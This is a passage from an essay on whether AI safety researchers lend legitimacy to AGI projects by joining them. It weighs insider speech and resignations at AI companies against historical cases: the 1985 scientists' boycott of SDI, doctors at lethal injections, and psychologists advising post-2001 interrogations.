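Their case centres on the stag hunt, a problem in game theory that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters must each decide whether to hunt a stag or catch a rabbit, without knowing what the other will do. Catching the stag takes both of them, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4, a rabbit 3 and coming home with nothing 0. If a hunter thinks her partner will go for the stag with probability *p*, hunting it is worth 4*p* to her on average. She should hunt it only if 4*p* is more than 3, so *p* must be above 75 per cent. If both hunters want the stag but each thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the other will help, both will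 go home with rabbits.

Bagiński and Buteau describe a stag hunt in which the stag is an international agreement not to build dangerous AI and the rabbit is making one company slightly safer. They don't ask anyone to give up their current work first. A researcher can keep working while saying that she would support a halt if others did, much as the United States kept its nuclear weapons while it negotiated to reduce them. Each such statement raises everyone else's estimate of the probability that others will cooperate. One Anthropic employee who commented on the essay reasoned this way. He thought the race was reckless and would probably have quit if large numbers of people at other companies felt the same, but he saw no sign that they did.

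A state AGI project would make a halt harder to coordinate, because a rival government would probably need to take part as well. Knowing what American researchers think would not help anyone predict what Chinese officials would do, but it could still change what American legislators are willing to propose.

Bagiński and Buteau also thought that silence changes people. Someone joins with ambitious plans, makes one reasonable compromise after another, and ends up staying mainly because a worse person might replace her. They suggested that anyone about to join ask herself how surprised she would be if she later quit with regret or stopped pushing for change. Outsiders also can't tell silent recruits apart, so those who came for the salary can claim they came to help. A public statement that requires personal sacrifice is better evidence of a recruit's motives.

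### The argument over speaking out

The essay started a long argument in its comments, mostly between Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book calling for a halt to the race to superintelligence.

Nanda thought a ban was politically out of reach, and he didn't think alignment was hard enough to require one. He also expected that public statements would either go unnoticed or backfire by making people at the company resent the trouble. He worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them, though he wasn't much worried about anyone getting fired. Another commenter replied that if managers would react that way, Nanda had less reason to expect much influence in the first place.

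Soares replied that policymakers are confused about whether the race and its dangers are real, partly because people at the companies rarely say they would prefer that there were no race. Several elected officials had told him something similar. He thought warning of risks was very different from asking the world to shut down everyone in the race, including the insiders themselves. If insiders all keep quiet to protect their influence, politicians who look to them for a warning won't get one.

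They also disagreed about whether a small number of employees speaking out would matter. Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees were willing to say such a thing, and thought a few more voices would only add to the confusion, because Hinton was already saying that AI was dangerous and safety staff disagreed among themselves. Soares thought that even a dozen respected people at one company could make the view acceptable there, and that its leaders might eventually be able to say it too. Nanda had more sympathy with this aim, but thought an internal memo would serve it better than a public statement.

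Nanda and Soares disagreed most sharply about interviews. Nanda said companies let staff talk to the media only if they trust them not to cause embarrassment. He thought this was normal, but conceded that people who took his own interviews for his full opinion might draw the wrong conclusions. Soares thought this problem was far more serious, because companies use alignment research to justify continuing dangerous work. He called the complicity of alignment researchers "a key enabling factor for the race". He thought policymakers would be much more likely to become alarmed if these researchers all resigned and gave the race as their reason.

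Nanda doubted that safety researchers lend their employer legitimacy. He argued that to a policymaker, "alignment research" can mean almost any work on getting a model to do what people want. Most people who do such work don't think much about AGI and wouldn't quit, so a company could present them as its alignment team. He accepted that a mass resignation might have some effect as whistleblowing, but wasn't sure how much.

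The former OpenAI researcher who remembered being afraid to speak had once agreed with Nanda but now sided with Soares. He thought fear of bad publicity was a herd instinct, with nearly everyone watching everyone else, and that quiet influence did little in the long run except strengthen the taboo. He cited Washington, where opinion shifted suddenly after the release of ChatGPT and outpaced the insiders' patient efforts. Someone else pointed out that ChatGPT had changed people's minds by showing them what AI could do, which is little evidence of what a few brave statements would achieve.

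Nanda had the stronger argument about mass resignation, since most officials can't judge a safety team for themselves. But his reasons for keeping quiet also support premise 4. If insiders lose influence by speaking out, sensible insiders will say less than they believe, and outsiders will underestimate how many of them are alarmed. He could still be right to stay if the good he does inside outweighs what the public loses by not hearing from him.

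### What happened when insiders spoke

Events in 2026 tested some of these predictions. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon publicly resigned after three years of research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Two senior Anthropic researchers supported some of his claims while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

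The letter asked for much less than a ban, so it doesn't refute Nanda's guess about the 50, but it does show that a great many insiders will sign something. Soares, citing Hubinger, guessed in 2025 that Anthropic would tolerate this kind of candour, and so far he seems to have been right.

Coxon's posts also drew wide attention, reaching 100 million people within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, later counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn in 2024. These figures make it hard to argue that nobody would notice, though views are a poor measure of changed minds. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) mentioned efforts by legislators to suspend AI progress until there is federal oversight, but nothing suggests that Coxon's posts caused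 them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then, as paddo noted, published a plan to keep building. Insiders can evidently tell the public a great deal without halting the work, at least when their employer is willing to agree with them, so someone outside still has to turn the information into law.

### How insiders can help the opposition

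Outsiders had been giving much the same warning as Coxon for years, and people listened to him partly because he had worked at both companies. An opposition that loses a critic to a state AGI project might later get that critic back as a better witness, who knows which safety tests the project skipped and who decided to skip them.

In the 1960s Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, learned that it had been studying hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama since 1932 without treating them. He complained to his superiors twice, but the study continued. In 1972 he told a journalist what he knew, and the government ended the study within months of the first story. Critics outside the Service would have had great trouble finding out about the study, let alone proving what the Service had done.

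Unlike Buxtun, Daniel Ellsberg gave away military secrets when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. He might have spent the rest of his life in prison if a judge had not dismissed the case over government misconduct. Opponents of the project can't count on many recruits taking that risk. Even people who leave may say nothing for years, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did after he left the Manhattan Project.

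Premise 4 is therefore much stronger for secret projects than for public ones. On a public, civilian-led project like Apollo, a recruit could testify, publish and resign publicly, and the opposition might gain more from her than it lost. On a project as secret as the Manhattan Project, the opposition would lose her as a critic as soon as she joined and might wait decades to hear what she had seen.

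## The scientists' boycott of the Star Wars programme

In 1985 thousands of American scientists publicly refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, partly because they thought their names would help the programme. President Reagan had proposed SDI in 1983 to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by shooting down missiles in flight. The administration planned to spend $26 billion over five years on research into lasers, particle beams, interceptors and the software to control them.

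### The pledge

In 1984 the SDI office in the Pentagon set up a branch under the astrophysicist James Ionson to bring in universities and small businesses. The following March he briefed 240 academics from 124 institutions on the research he wanted, according to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO* (1988). By May, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, were campaigning against SDI grants. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, also started a petition, and the two groups were soon circulating a common text across the country.

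*The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reprints the boycott pledge in full. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Most of their reasons concerned the missile shield. They thought no defence could reliably protect the population against a Soviet attack, and that a weaker one would speed up the arms race and endanger existing treaties. They also feared that secrecy would spread into university laboratories, because officials admitted they might classify a project once it succeeded.

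The signers' last reason was that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to the programme and "give legitimacy to this program" just when officials wanted prestigious universities to help win over Congress. They wrote that a researcher who opposed SDI but took its money should recognise that she was adding to its political acceptance. Neither her private opinion nor the harmlessness of her own project changed that.

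When the boycotting scientists objected to lending the programme a name, they mainly meant their university's, so their argument also applies to researchers who aren't well known. An unknown graduate student has little reputation to lend an AGI project, but her joining might still allow a minister to announce that Oxford or MIT is taking part.

### What officials wanted from the universities

The main evidence that officials wanted this effect is a remark Ionson reportedly made at the March briefing. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, told graduating students on 3 June that Ionson had said university researchers would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and make Congress more generous with its funding (MIT, 1985). Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* (1985) gave the same account.

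Ionson denied having any such motive. That October, a student journalist asked him about another quotation, in which he had supposedly spoken of selling something to Congress. He replied that he had only meant showing legislators good ideas that others had dismissed as crackpot, and that he was not trying to gather political support (Becker, 1985, *SDI director says Soviets have shield*). When Charles asked him in 1988 whether the branch had been partly a way to build support for SDI in universities, he said, "That's garbage, absolute garbage" (*Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*).

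Nobody can check his motives, but other evidence fits Gray's account better. Ionson angered the presidents of Caltech, MIT and Stanford by claiming that their universities belonged to consortia working on major SDI projects. They answered that the members were individual researchers or semi-autonomous centres. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that scientists from industrial and government laboratories complained in 1986 that the administration was giving a false impression of almost unanimous scientific support. In an article on the boycott in Science for the People's *Science and the Military* (1988), Steve Nadis quoted General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, as saying that many of the signers were people "I would like very much to have in favor of what we're doing".

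The programme also wanted scientists for their work. Ionson said his orders were to involve the most brilliant minds in the country. When many of them refused, he said two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. If he believed that, he would have expected the refusals to do little harm to the research, but hiring two unknown scientists could not replace a Nobel laureate's approval.

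### Whether a disclaimer helps

Gray told the graduates that nobody should take SDI research at MIT as an institutional endorsement, and that he was telling the government the same. "This university will not be so used," he said. But he did not forbid the research, because he thought a university should stay neutral on political questions that do not directly affect its own work. His provost, Francis Low, had argued a few days earlier that the same freedom lets professors criticise a programme or work on it.

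The Cornell physicist David Mermin did not think a statement like Gray's could work. He told Physics Today that "no set of disclaimers can neutralize the implicit scientific endorsement" that each application for funding would convey to Congress.

Gray and Mermin were partly talking about different endorsements. Gray could speak for MIT, and a legislator who heard him had no excuse for treating an MIT contract as MIT's approval. Mermin worried that Congress would read approval into the applications themselves, and a university president cannot disclaim that approval for his researchers. The researchers would have had to say what they thought of the missile shield, and grant applicants seldom volunteer that they think the whole programme is a fantasy. Few members of Congress follow commencement speeches, so a disclaimer made in one may also fail to reach the people who might draw the wrong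 conclusion.

Universities could disclaim the endorsement that their researchers' participation implied, or they could add to it. Cornell made researchers tell SDI not to use the university's name in publicity. In September 1985 the University of Michigan's regents passed a resolution, printed in The Michigan Daily, that defended each scholar's right to take part or refuse but also "encouraged" those who wanted to take part to do so. Gordon Kane, a physicist there, called this an unusually political statement for the regents.

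### Who signed and who applied

Physics Today reported that the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students by 13 May 1986. The totals for that year reached about 3,850 faculty and senior researchers, and 2,850 students and people early in their careers. Nadis gave a later figure of more than 7,000 in the United States, including 57 per cent of the faculty in the twenty highest-rated physics departments. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed by the end of September 1985.

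On the other side, the programme counted some 3,000 inquiries from academics. Ionson called them proposals when he spoke to Becker and said that each involved at least three people, which would make about 9,000 people if nobody appeared twice. That is more than the number of signers, but neither count is a good measure of commitment. An inquiry did not oblige anyone to join the programme, and a physicist who studied distant galaxies gave up little by promising not to take missile-defence money.

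Signers and applicants also tended to come from different fields. The director of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts, according to Physics Today. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, Abrahamson's assistant, thought that only a small percentage of people in technical fields and engineering had signed, and pointed out that very little SDI research was basic research.

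The boycott deprived the programme of scientists' approval much more than of their labour. The programme did not run short of academics. Three years after the pledge began, Ionson's branch had a budget of $108 million, enough for about 550 contracts, roughly half of them in universities.

### What physicists thought

People who disagree with a petition don't sign it, so the pledge alone could not show what most physicists believed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against SDI, paid a polling firm to find out. The firm picked 549 physicists at random from the American Physical Society's membership list and interviewed each of them for about 25 minutes. Physics Today published the results in June 1986:

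| Question | Against SDI | For SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the wrong or the right direction? | 54% | 29% |
| Should the US deploy SDI systems? | 62% | 23% |
| Should it test them? | 49% | 43% |
| Should it do basic laboratory research on them? | 21% | 77% |

Opposition was strongest among respondents who said they knew the most about SDI. The sample was not especially hostile to Reagan, since 47 per cent approved of his general performance and 50 per cent disapproved.

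The last row of the table is awkward for both sides. The signers refused to do even basic research for SDI, which 77 per cent of physicists favoured. But the row also suggests that Congress could have been badly wrong to take a physicist's acceptance of SDI money as support for deployment. Since 62 per cent opposed deployment, the two groups add up to 139 per cent, so at least 39 per cent must have favoured the research but opposed deployment. Only 23 per cent favoured deployment, so they made up at most 30 per cent (23 in 77) of those who favoured the research.

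So a legislator who assumed that a physicist who favoured the research also wanted the shield built would have been wrong at least 70 per cent of the time. Physicists who applied for contracts were probably keener on the shield than those who only approved of others doing the work, so legislators may have been wrong about them less often. Still, premise 3 of the legitimation argument requires this mistake, and legislators could often have made it.

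### Objections to the boycott

Jack Ruina, a professor at MIT, shared the signers' worries about SDI's goals but thought a boycott was the wrong response. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that academics depend on their colleagues' judgement of their work, which is healthy as long as they judge academic merit. He thought that when colleagues also judge whose cause is just, and press each other to turn down research on those grounds, they damage the conditions that research needs. Ionson made a similar complaint, saying that graduate students had written to him because others had encouraged them to take their names off proposals.

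Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, saw no real danger to scientists who wanted SDI work. He noted that some opponents had first wanted to ban it from the campus but had backed off. There was also pressure on opponents of the research. Kane had the impression that people in Michigan's engineering college who wanted to speak out against SDI research expected to be punished for it. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told a Senate committee that he was not particularly interested in providing funding, "even for basic research", to places where someone was outspoken in rejecting the department's aims.

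Even so, Ruina had identified a real problem. A voluntary pledge still works partly through the disapproval of colleagues, which is hardest to resist for people without secure jobs. AI safety is a much smaller field than physics, so if a junior researcher wanted to join a state AGI project, the people urging her to refuse might also review her next paper.

Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, would not sign a separate statement against SDI by the Union of Concerned Scientists, though Robert Wilson, who had shared his Nobel Prize, did. Penzias thought a scientist should wait for the data before taking sides, and that it would be dishonest to use his credentials to take a position on a research programme he had not studied. *Against research?*, an editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, described it as understandable for a scientist to refuse on grounds of conscience to build a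 killer weapon, but not to refuse to do research on a defence.

Penzias was right about scientists who had not studied the subject. Thomsen makes the reasonable suggestion that anyone signing such a statement should at least have read several papers or heard several talks by experts, and have considered more than one point of view. But his rule has to apply to both sides. If taking an SDI contract already made the programme more credible in Congress, scientists who took one while they waited for the data were also lending their credentials before the results were in. Some of the signers' reasons also did not depend on the research results. For example, a laser experiment could not show whether the Soviet Union would answer a partial shield with more missiles.

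### A panel member resigns

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, thought he could settle one of the technical questions without waiting for the research. Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* that the SDI office invited him in May 1985 to join a panel on the computing the shield would need, at $1,000 a day. He was an excellent recruit for a programme that needed credibility, because he had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had never objected to defence research.

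Parnas resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. He published them that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), where he stressed that his conclusions did not rest on politics. He argued that programmers would have to write the software without knowing what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, since the enemy could change them on the day. They could not test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would be over before they could fix anything. He concluded that nobody could ever be confident the software would work, because large programs become reliable only when people use them, find the errors and correct them.

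The New York Times (1985) quoted his letter to the SDI office, in which he wrote that scientists had a duty to reply to the president that "we have no technological magic" to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The official who received it answered that SDI was a research programme and that computers could simulate an attack well enough for testing.

Parnas's colleagues on the panel continued its work. Two of them, chairman Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, debated him publicly at MIT later that year. Seitz argued that engineers could make the software manageable by organising the system as a hierarchy of separate parts. Bowyer, who turned the debate into teaching material in *"Star Wars" Revisited* (2002), thought Seitz had shown how one might build the system but not how anyone could test it. He expected most students to find Parnas's technical argument essentially correct.

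Other scientists had different reasons for staying in the programme. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) told his interviewer that people who knew Reagan's version of SDI was not real had repeatedly told him it was "good for my laboratory". Old friends wrote to him suggesting that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate. Others held that the government should fund SDI even if the shield was impossible, because good research would result. Parnas wrote one of his eight essays against that view, arguing that the military funds software research inefficiently.

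None of these people needed to believe in the shield, and an outsider reading a list of contractors could not have known that they didn't. Parnas held them partly responsible for the misunderstanding. In a passage printed by Science for the People, he wrote that scientists who worked on SDI "allow themselves to be counted" among those who thought it could succeed. If they were truly professional, he added, they would make it very clear that a trustworthy shield was impossible. He conceded that his own resignation would not stop the programme, but thought there would be no programme if everyone who knew better refused to work on it.

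Roy Woodruff, who was much more closely involved in the programme, had a similar worry. He managed research on X-ray lasers at the Livermore weapons laboratory. The physicist Edward Teller and his associate Lowell Wood, also at Livermore, were reporting on this research to the president and military chiefs, and Woodruff considered their reports far too optimistic. He gave up his post in October 1985 because staying "lent my personal technical credibility" to their statements. He still supported the research and objected only to how they described it. By his own account, the laboratory then moved him to an entry-level job.

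Parnas fared better. He had expected to lose all his military contracts but did not, and his resignation received wide coverage in the United States, Canada and Europe. He could also publish his reasons in full because they depended on what programmers already knew about software, not on secret information.

### What Congress paid for

The pledge was meant to persuade Congress, so SDI's budget is the obvious place to look for its effects. The table shows the Pentagon's share of SDI funding in billions of dollars. The sums granted up to 1987 and the request for 1988 are from the Congressional Budget Office.

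| Fiscal year | Requested | Granted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |

Congress gave SDI more money every year, and more than twice as much in 1987 as in 1985. It gave much less than the administration asked for, but it had already cut the 1985 request by about a fifth in 1984, before anyone had written a pledge. The 1986 budget is also weak evidence of the boycott's effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes $2.5 Billion for 'Star Wars' Research* reported that a House panel voted for $2.5 billion in autumn 1985, less than the $2.75 billion in a separate authorisation bill, but the pledge was then only a few months old.

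The boycott had a better chance of having an effect in 1986, when Congress was working on the 1987 budget. The organisers announced their totals at a press conference in Washington in May. On 12 August the House voted by 239 to 176 to lower the Pentagon's SDI authorisation from $3.4 billion to $2.85 billion, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress*. To decide that vote, the boycott would have had to change the votes of at least 32 members. Nadis looked for evidence of its influence and found nobody who could quantify it.

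Congress had other reasons to save money. A new law on the federal deficit was forcing it to cut spending, and in March 1986 the Senate Budget Committee voted to take $25 billion off a $311.6 billion defence request, Physics Today reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) reported that defence spending had fallen 7 per cent after inflation over two years. SDI had also spent only 2.5 per cent of its money five months into the 1985 fiscal year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*, and opponents planned to use that figure in the next budget debate.

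The deficit does not fully explain the cut to SDI. The committee wanted to cut the whole defence request by 8 per cent, while SDI lost a third of what had been requested for it. But the administration had asked for nearly 80 per cent more than SDI received the year before, and legislators find it easier to refuse a large increase than to close an existing programme. Some of the difference between the two cuts would probably have existed even if no physicist had spoken out.

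The boycott is even harder to separate from other criticism by scientists. By 1988 more than 2,100 people from over 130 government and industrial laboratories had signed the letter complaining about false claims of unanimity. They urged Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but did not refuse to work on it. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Labs, one of the first signers, explained that for people in such laboratories, pledging to refuse would be the same as saying they wanted to quit. A Senate aide told Nadis that the effect came from all these statements together, since some scientists refused the work and others did it but said they were very concerned. Insiders can evidently strengthen outside opposition without leaving, at least on a programme open enough for them to write to Congress.

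The people involved disagreed about how much the boycott had achieved. In October 1987 a spokesman for the SDI office said it had had "absolutely no impact". Some congressional aides called it the biggest thing so far in the campaign against Star Wars. Nadis, writing for a magazine that had opposed military research since the Vietnam War, thought the boycott had clearly had an effect but doubted that anyone could measure it. Abrahamson is a more convincing witness because he had good reason to play the boycott down. In 1985 he dismissed SDI's opponents as a few sincere diehards, but a year later he said that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact".

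The boycott had very little impact on the public. Gronlund spoke to a conference of almost 300 peace activists in Texas and found that fewer than half had heard of it. In two national polls, the share of Americans who thought a Star Wars system could work fell only from 62 to 58 per cent between January and November 1985. If the boycott made a difference, it was mainly among legislators, their staff and other scientists. It probably slowed the growth of SDI's budget, and it made it very hard for officials to tell Congress that the country's physicists supported the programme.

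In one respect, refusing was much easier for the signers than it is for AI safety researchers. The signers thought the shield was a mistake, and few of them had hoped to make it less dangerous from the inside, so they lost nothing they valued if SDI went ahead with worse physicists. A safety researcher who refuses to join an AGI project has to worry about what happens if it goes ahead without her.

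## Doctors at executions and psychologists at interrogations

Doctors who refuse to help with an execution also worry that the prisoner may die in pain if somebody unskilled takes their place. Psychologists whom the US government asked to advise interrogators after 2001 had to consider what would happen to the detainees without them. Both professions have associations with codes of ethics that can require every member to refuse, whereas the physicists who boycotted SDI had to collect signatures.

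### Why the American Medical Association forbids it

Lethal injection borrows its methods from anaesthesia. Under the protocol an Oklahoma anaesthesiologist devised in 1977, the executioner injects a sedative, then a drug that paralyses the prisoner, and finally potassium chloride to stop the heart. Gawande (2006), in *When Law and Ethics Collide*, explained that officials liked the method partly because it looked like ordinary medicine. They could also ask doctors to help with technical problems and attest that it was painless.

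In 1980, when a state was first planning to use lethal injection, the American Medical Association (AMA) opposed doctors taking part. The AMA's code lets doctors support or oppose capital punishment, but forbids them to inject the drugs, give technical advice, watch the heart monitor or even attend as a physician. A doctor may give the prisoner a sedative beforehand if he asks for one, and may certify his death after someone else has pronounced it.

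The AMA objects to doctors taking part in executions mainly because doctors are supposed to preserve life, but it has also argued that their participation lends executions legitimacy. According to Henry's *AMA to Supreme Court*, the association told the justices in a brief that society wants to believe capital punishment is "somehow scientific—nearly antiseptic", and that doctors should have no part in this charade.

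Officials have used doctors to reassure judges. Gawande reported that several states promised doctors anonymity and then brought them to court to vouch for the procedure. It is less clear that doctors reassure the public. The paralysing drug may do more to make an execution look peaceful, because it stops a prisoner who is awake and in agony from moving or crying out.

### What doctors did in the death chamber

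Gawande, a surgeon who favoured the death penalty, found 15 medical professionals who had helped with executions. Four doctors and a nurse agreed to talk to him. Between them they had helped with at least 45 executions, and most said they had drifted into it.

A nurse worked at a prison whose warden planned to insert the intravenous lines for an execution himself, although he had never done it. The nurse was not going to let the warden stab the prisoner for half an hour, so he inserted the lines instead. Carlo Musso, an emergency doctor in Georgia, thought the death penalty inhumane and pointless, but his medical group took the contract when the doctors who had been helping with the state's executions pulled out. Musso compared a condemned man to a patient dying of cancer, "except his cancer is a court order", and thought it would be wrong to walk away from him. He gave his share of the fee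 to a shelter for abused children.

The philosophers Lawrence Nelson and Brandon Ashby defended this kind of reasoning in an article summarised in the Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011). They thought the record of botched executions was one of the strongest arguments for letting doctors take part, because a doctor can spare the prisoner needless risk. They claimed only that the work was not "strictly anathema" to medicine's ideals, not that it was good medicine. The anaesthesiologist David Waisel went further and argued that organised medicine has an obligation to let doctors take part, since it seems cruel to allow executions while keeping out the people who could perform them humanely.

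A doctor at an execution can prevent suffering only if that is part of her job. *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* (Alper, 2009) reports that doctors had attended all eleven of California's lethal injections to monitor heart rate and breathing. Yet Gawande reported that in six of the last eight, the execution logs showed the prisoner still breathing when technicians gave him the paralysing drug, so he may have been awake as he suffocated. Apparently nobody had asked the doctors to make sure he was unconscious and to stop the execution if he wasn't. At the first lethal injection in Texas, in 1982, two doctors watched the warden mix all the drugs together into a white sludge, and one doctor reportedly said "I could have told you that" only after it had happened.

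Doctors who did more than pronounce death at executions found it hard to stop. One doctor, whom Gawande called Dr A, at first agreed only to watch a heart monitor from behind a curtain. When the technicians couldn't find a vein, the team asked him to try. By about his fourth execution, he had put a catheter into a large vein near a prisoner's collarbone, which spared the man more needles but also made it possible to kill him on schedule. Dr B, who had helped with about 30 executions, refused to do anything but pronounce death, so the team found other people to do the rest.

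Gawande concluded that the ban was right. He argued that the prisoner is not really the doctor's patient, because he cannot refuse the doctor's help and isn't allowed to know her name, and that the help mainly serves the government. Gawande wanted a law against doctors and nurses taking part in executions. If the state then couldn't execute people without unconstitutional cruelty, he thought it should stop executing them.

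### The Morales execution

In February 2006 California was about to execute Michael Morales for the murder of Terri Winchell. On the 14th, Jeremy Fogel, a federal judge troubled by the execution logs, offered the state a choice. It could give Morales a lethal dose of the sedative alone, or have a qualified person verify that he was unconscious before he received the other two drugs. When Human Rights Watch asked why the state had not chosen the sedative alone, a spokesman for the attorney general said it "would take too long".

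The AMA and the anaesthesiologists' society protested at once, but within two days the prison had found two anaesthesiologists willing to attend. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *A Closer Look at the Ruling on Lethal Injections in California*, hiring them meant the execution could go ahead. Their presence quite literally legitimated the execution, since it made lawful something the judge would otherwise have stopped.

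The two doctors had expected to observe, but an appeals court indicated that they would have to intervene personally, with more medication, if Morales woke up or was in pain. They withdrew a few hours before the scheduled execution. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California* quotes their statement that they had hoped to help verify a humane procedure but that "what is being asked of us now is ethically unacceptable".

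Fogel then allowed the state to use the sedative alone that evening, provided a licensed professional injected it. According to the Associated Press' *California delays execution*, the prison could not find a doctor, a nurse or anybody else licensed to inject drugs who was willing to do it. The state called off the execution.

Under Fogel's earlier order, this led automatically to a full hearing on how California executed people. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman* describes what followed. In December 2006 Fogel ordered the state to revise its procedures, which he called "broken" but thought could be fixed. California spent the next decade trying to fix them. It proposed a one-drug method in 2015, which the state's regulatory office rejected at the end of 2016. Governor Gavin Newsom suspended executions in 2019. On 5 November 2026 he announced that he was commuting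 death sentences to life without parole, as Faheid and Sayers (2026) reported in *Newsom commutes sentences of all California death row prisoners*. Amnesty International's *Governor Newsom to Commute All Death Sentences in California* (2026) adds that he could not commute all of them himself and would ask the state Supreme Court to review the others.

California has not executed anyone since the two doctors withdrew. Lawyers, judges, regulators and a governor who had opposed the death penalty for decades also helped keep executions from resuming. The doctors' refusal did not change many minds about the punishment. The Marshall Project (2026) reported that voters narrowly rejected abolition in 2012 and 2016, and that California courts had handed down more than 200 new death sentences since the state's last execution. But if the doctors had stayed, the state would probably have executed Morales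 that night, and the hearing that exposed its procedures might never have taken place.

### Why refusal worked in California and not elsewhere

The two doctors could stop the execution because a judge had ruled that it could not go ahead without someone like them. Prisoners' lawyers saw how useful this was and argued in many states that the three-drug method was constitutional only if highly trained medical staff supervised it. Alper quotes a spokesman for California's attorney general complaining that opponents of the death penalty wanted courts to require licensed professionals precisely because medical ethics forbade them to take part.

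Where no court required doctors to take part in executions, officials found substitutes. Illinois and Kentucky passed laws that kept doctors out of executions, and officials in both states planned to use nurses instead. The Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's method in 2008. In 2010, American states executed forty people by lethal injection.

The professional ban was also much weaker than it sounds. The AMA can do no more than expel a doctor, and in 2009 about 80 per cent of American doctors weren't members. A 1999 survey found that just 3 per cent of doctors knew of any guidelines on executions. Dr A said he had never heard of the ban and would not have got involved if he had.

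State medical boards can take away a doctor's licence, but Alper found that none had ever disciplined a doctor for taking part in a lethal injection. Courts in Georgia, California and North Carolina had all ruled against attempts to make boards discipline these doctors, reasoning that a board cannot punish a doctor for doing what state law provides for. North Carolina's board tried hardest, warning doctors in January 2007 that they might face discipline, and executions there stopped. The prison department sued and won in 2009, but other legal disputes kept executions from resuming for years afterwards.

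Private certification gave the profession more leverage. The American Board of Anesthesiology announced in *Capital Punishment* that from February 2010 it might revoke the certificate of any anaesthesiologist who took part in an execution by lethal injection. Many hospitals will not employ an anaesthesiologist without one. Corrections1 reported that nobody had yet lost a certificate, but several anaesthesiologists said the threat was already discouraging participation. One who had advised prison officials on doses said it would deter him. Nelson and Ashby objected that a medical society may expel a member but should not be able to take away her livelihood over a question on which reasonable people disagree.

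### Psychologists and the "war on terror"

After the attacks of September 2001, two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, helped the CIA design a harsh interrogation programme that included waterboarding. Justice Department lawyers approved the methods in August 2002, reasoning partly that interrogators who had consulted psychologists did not intend to cause lasting mental harm. In 2005 the department's lawyers again relied on the role of medical and psychological staff, who were supposed to watch the sessions and stop them if necessary.

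Officials used psychologists to justify the interrogation programme in secret memos. Mitchell and Jessen weren't famous, but government lawyers wanted a professional opinion, and a little-known psychologist could supply one. If a state AGI project's main audience is similarly a government lawyer, it might need only someone with the right job title to sign a safety assessment.

Military psychologists at Guantánamo Bay advised interrogators on how to question detainees. In June 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) convened a task force to decide whether this was ethical. The task force concluded that it was, reasoning that psychologists' training helps keep interrogations safe and ethical for everyone involved. It also said that psychologists must never take part in torture or in cruel or degrading treatment, and must report it if they see it. The APA's board adopted the task force's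 report within about a week.

Six of the nine voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies or had close ties to them. They left the definition of torture to American law, which the Justice Department was then reading very narrowly.

### Whether psychologists made interrogations safer

Michael Gelles, a member of the task force, had good reason to believe that insiders could prevent harm. He was chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, which had investigators at Guantánamo. In late 2002 he saw records of how military interrogators were treating Mohammed al-Qahtani, a Saudi detainee. A psychologist who had refused to work with the military would not have seen them. Gelles objected, and his director took the matter to the navy's top lawyer, Alberto Mora, who pressed the Pentagon until Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld withdrew his approval of the harshest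 methods in January 2003.

That October, another psychologist at the base and a psychiatrist, who were both advising the interrogators, had drawn up a list of harsher techniques, although they warned that such methods might not produce accurate information. The psychiatrist later told investigators that they had been under growing pressure to get tougher, and that a memo without coercive techniques would not have gone very far. Officers used their ideas in a request to Washington, and Rumsfeld approved most of it.

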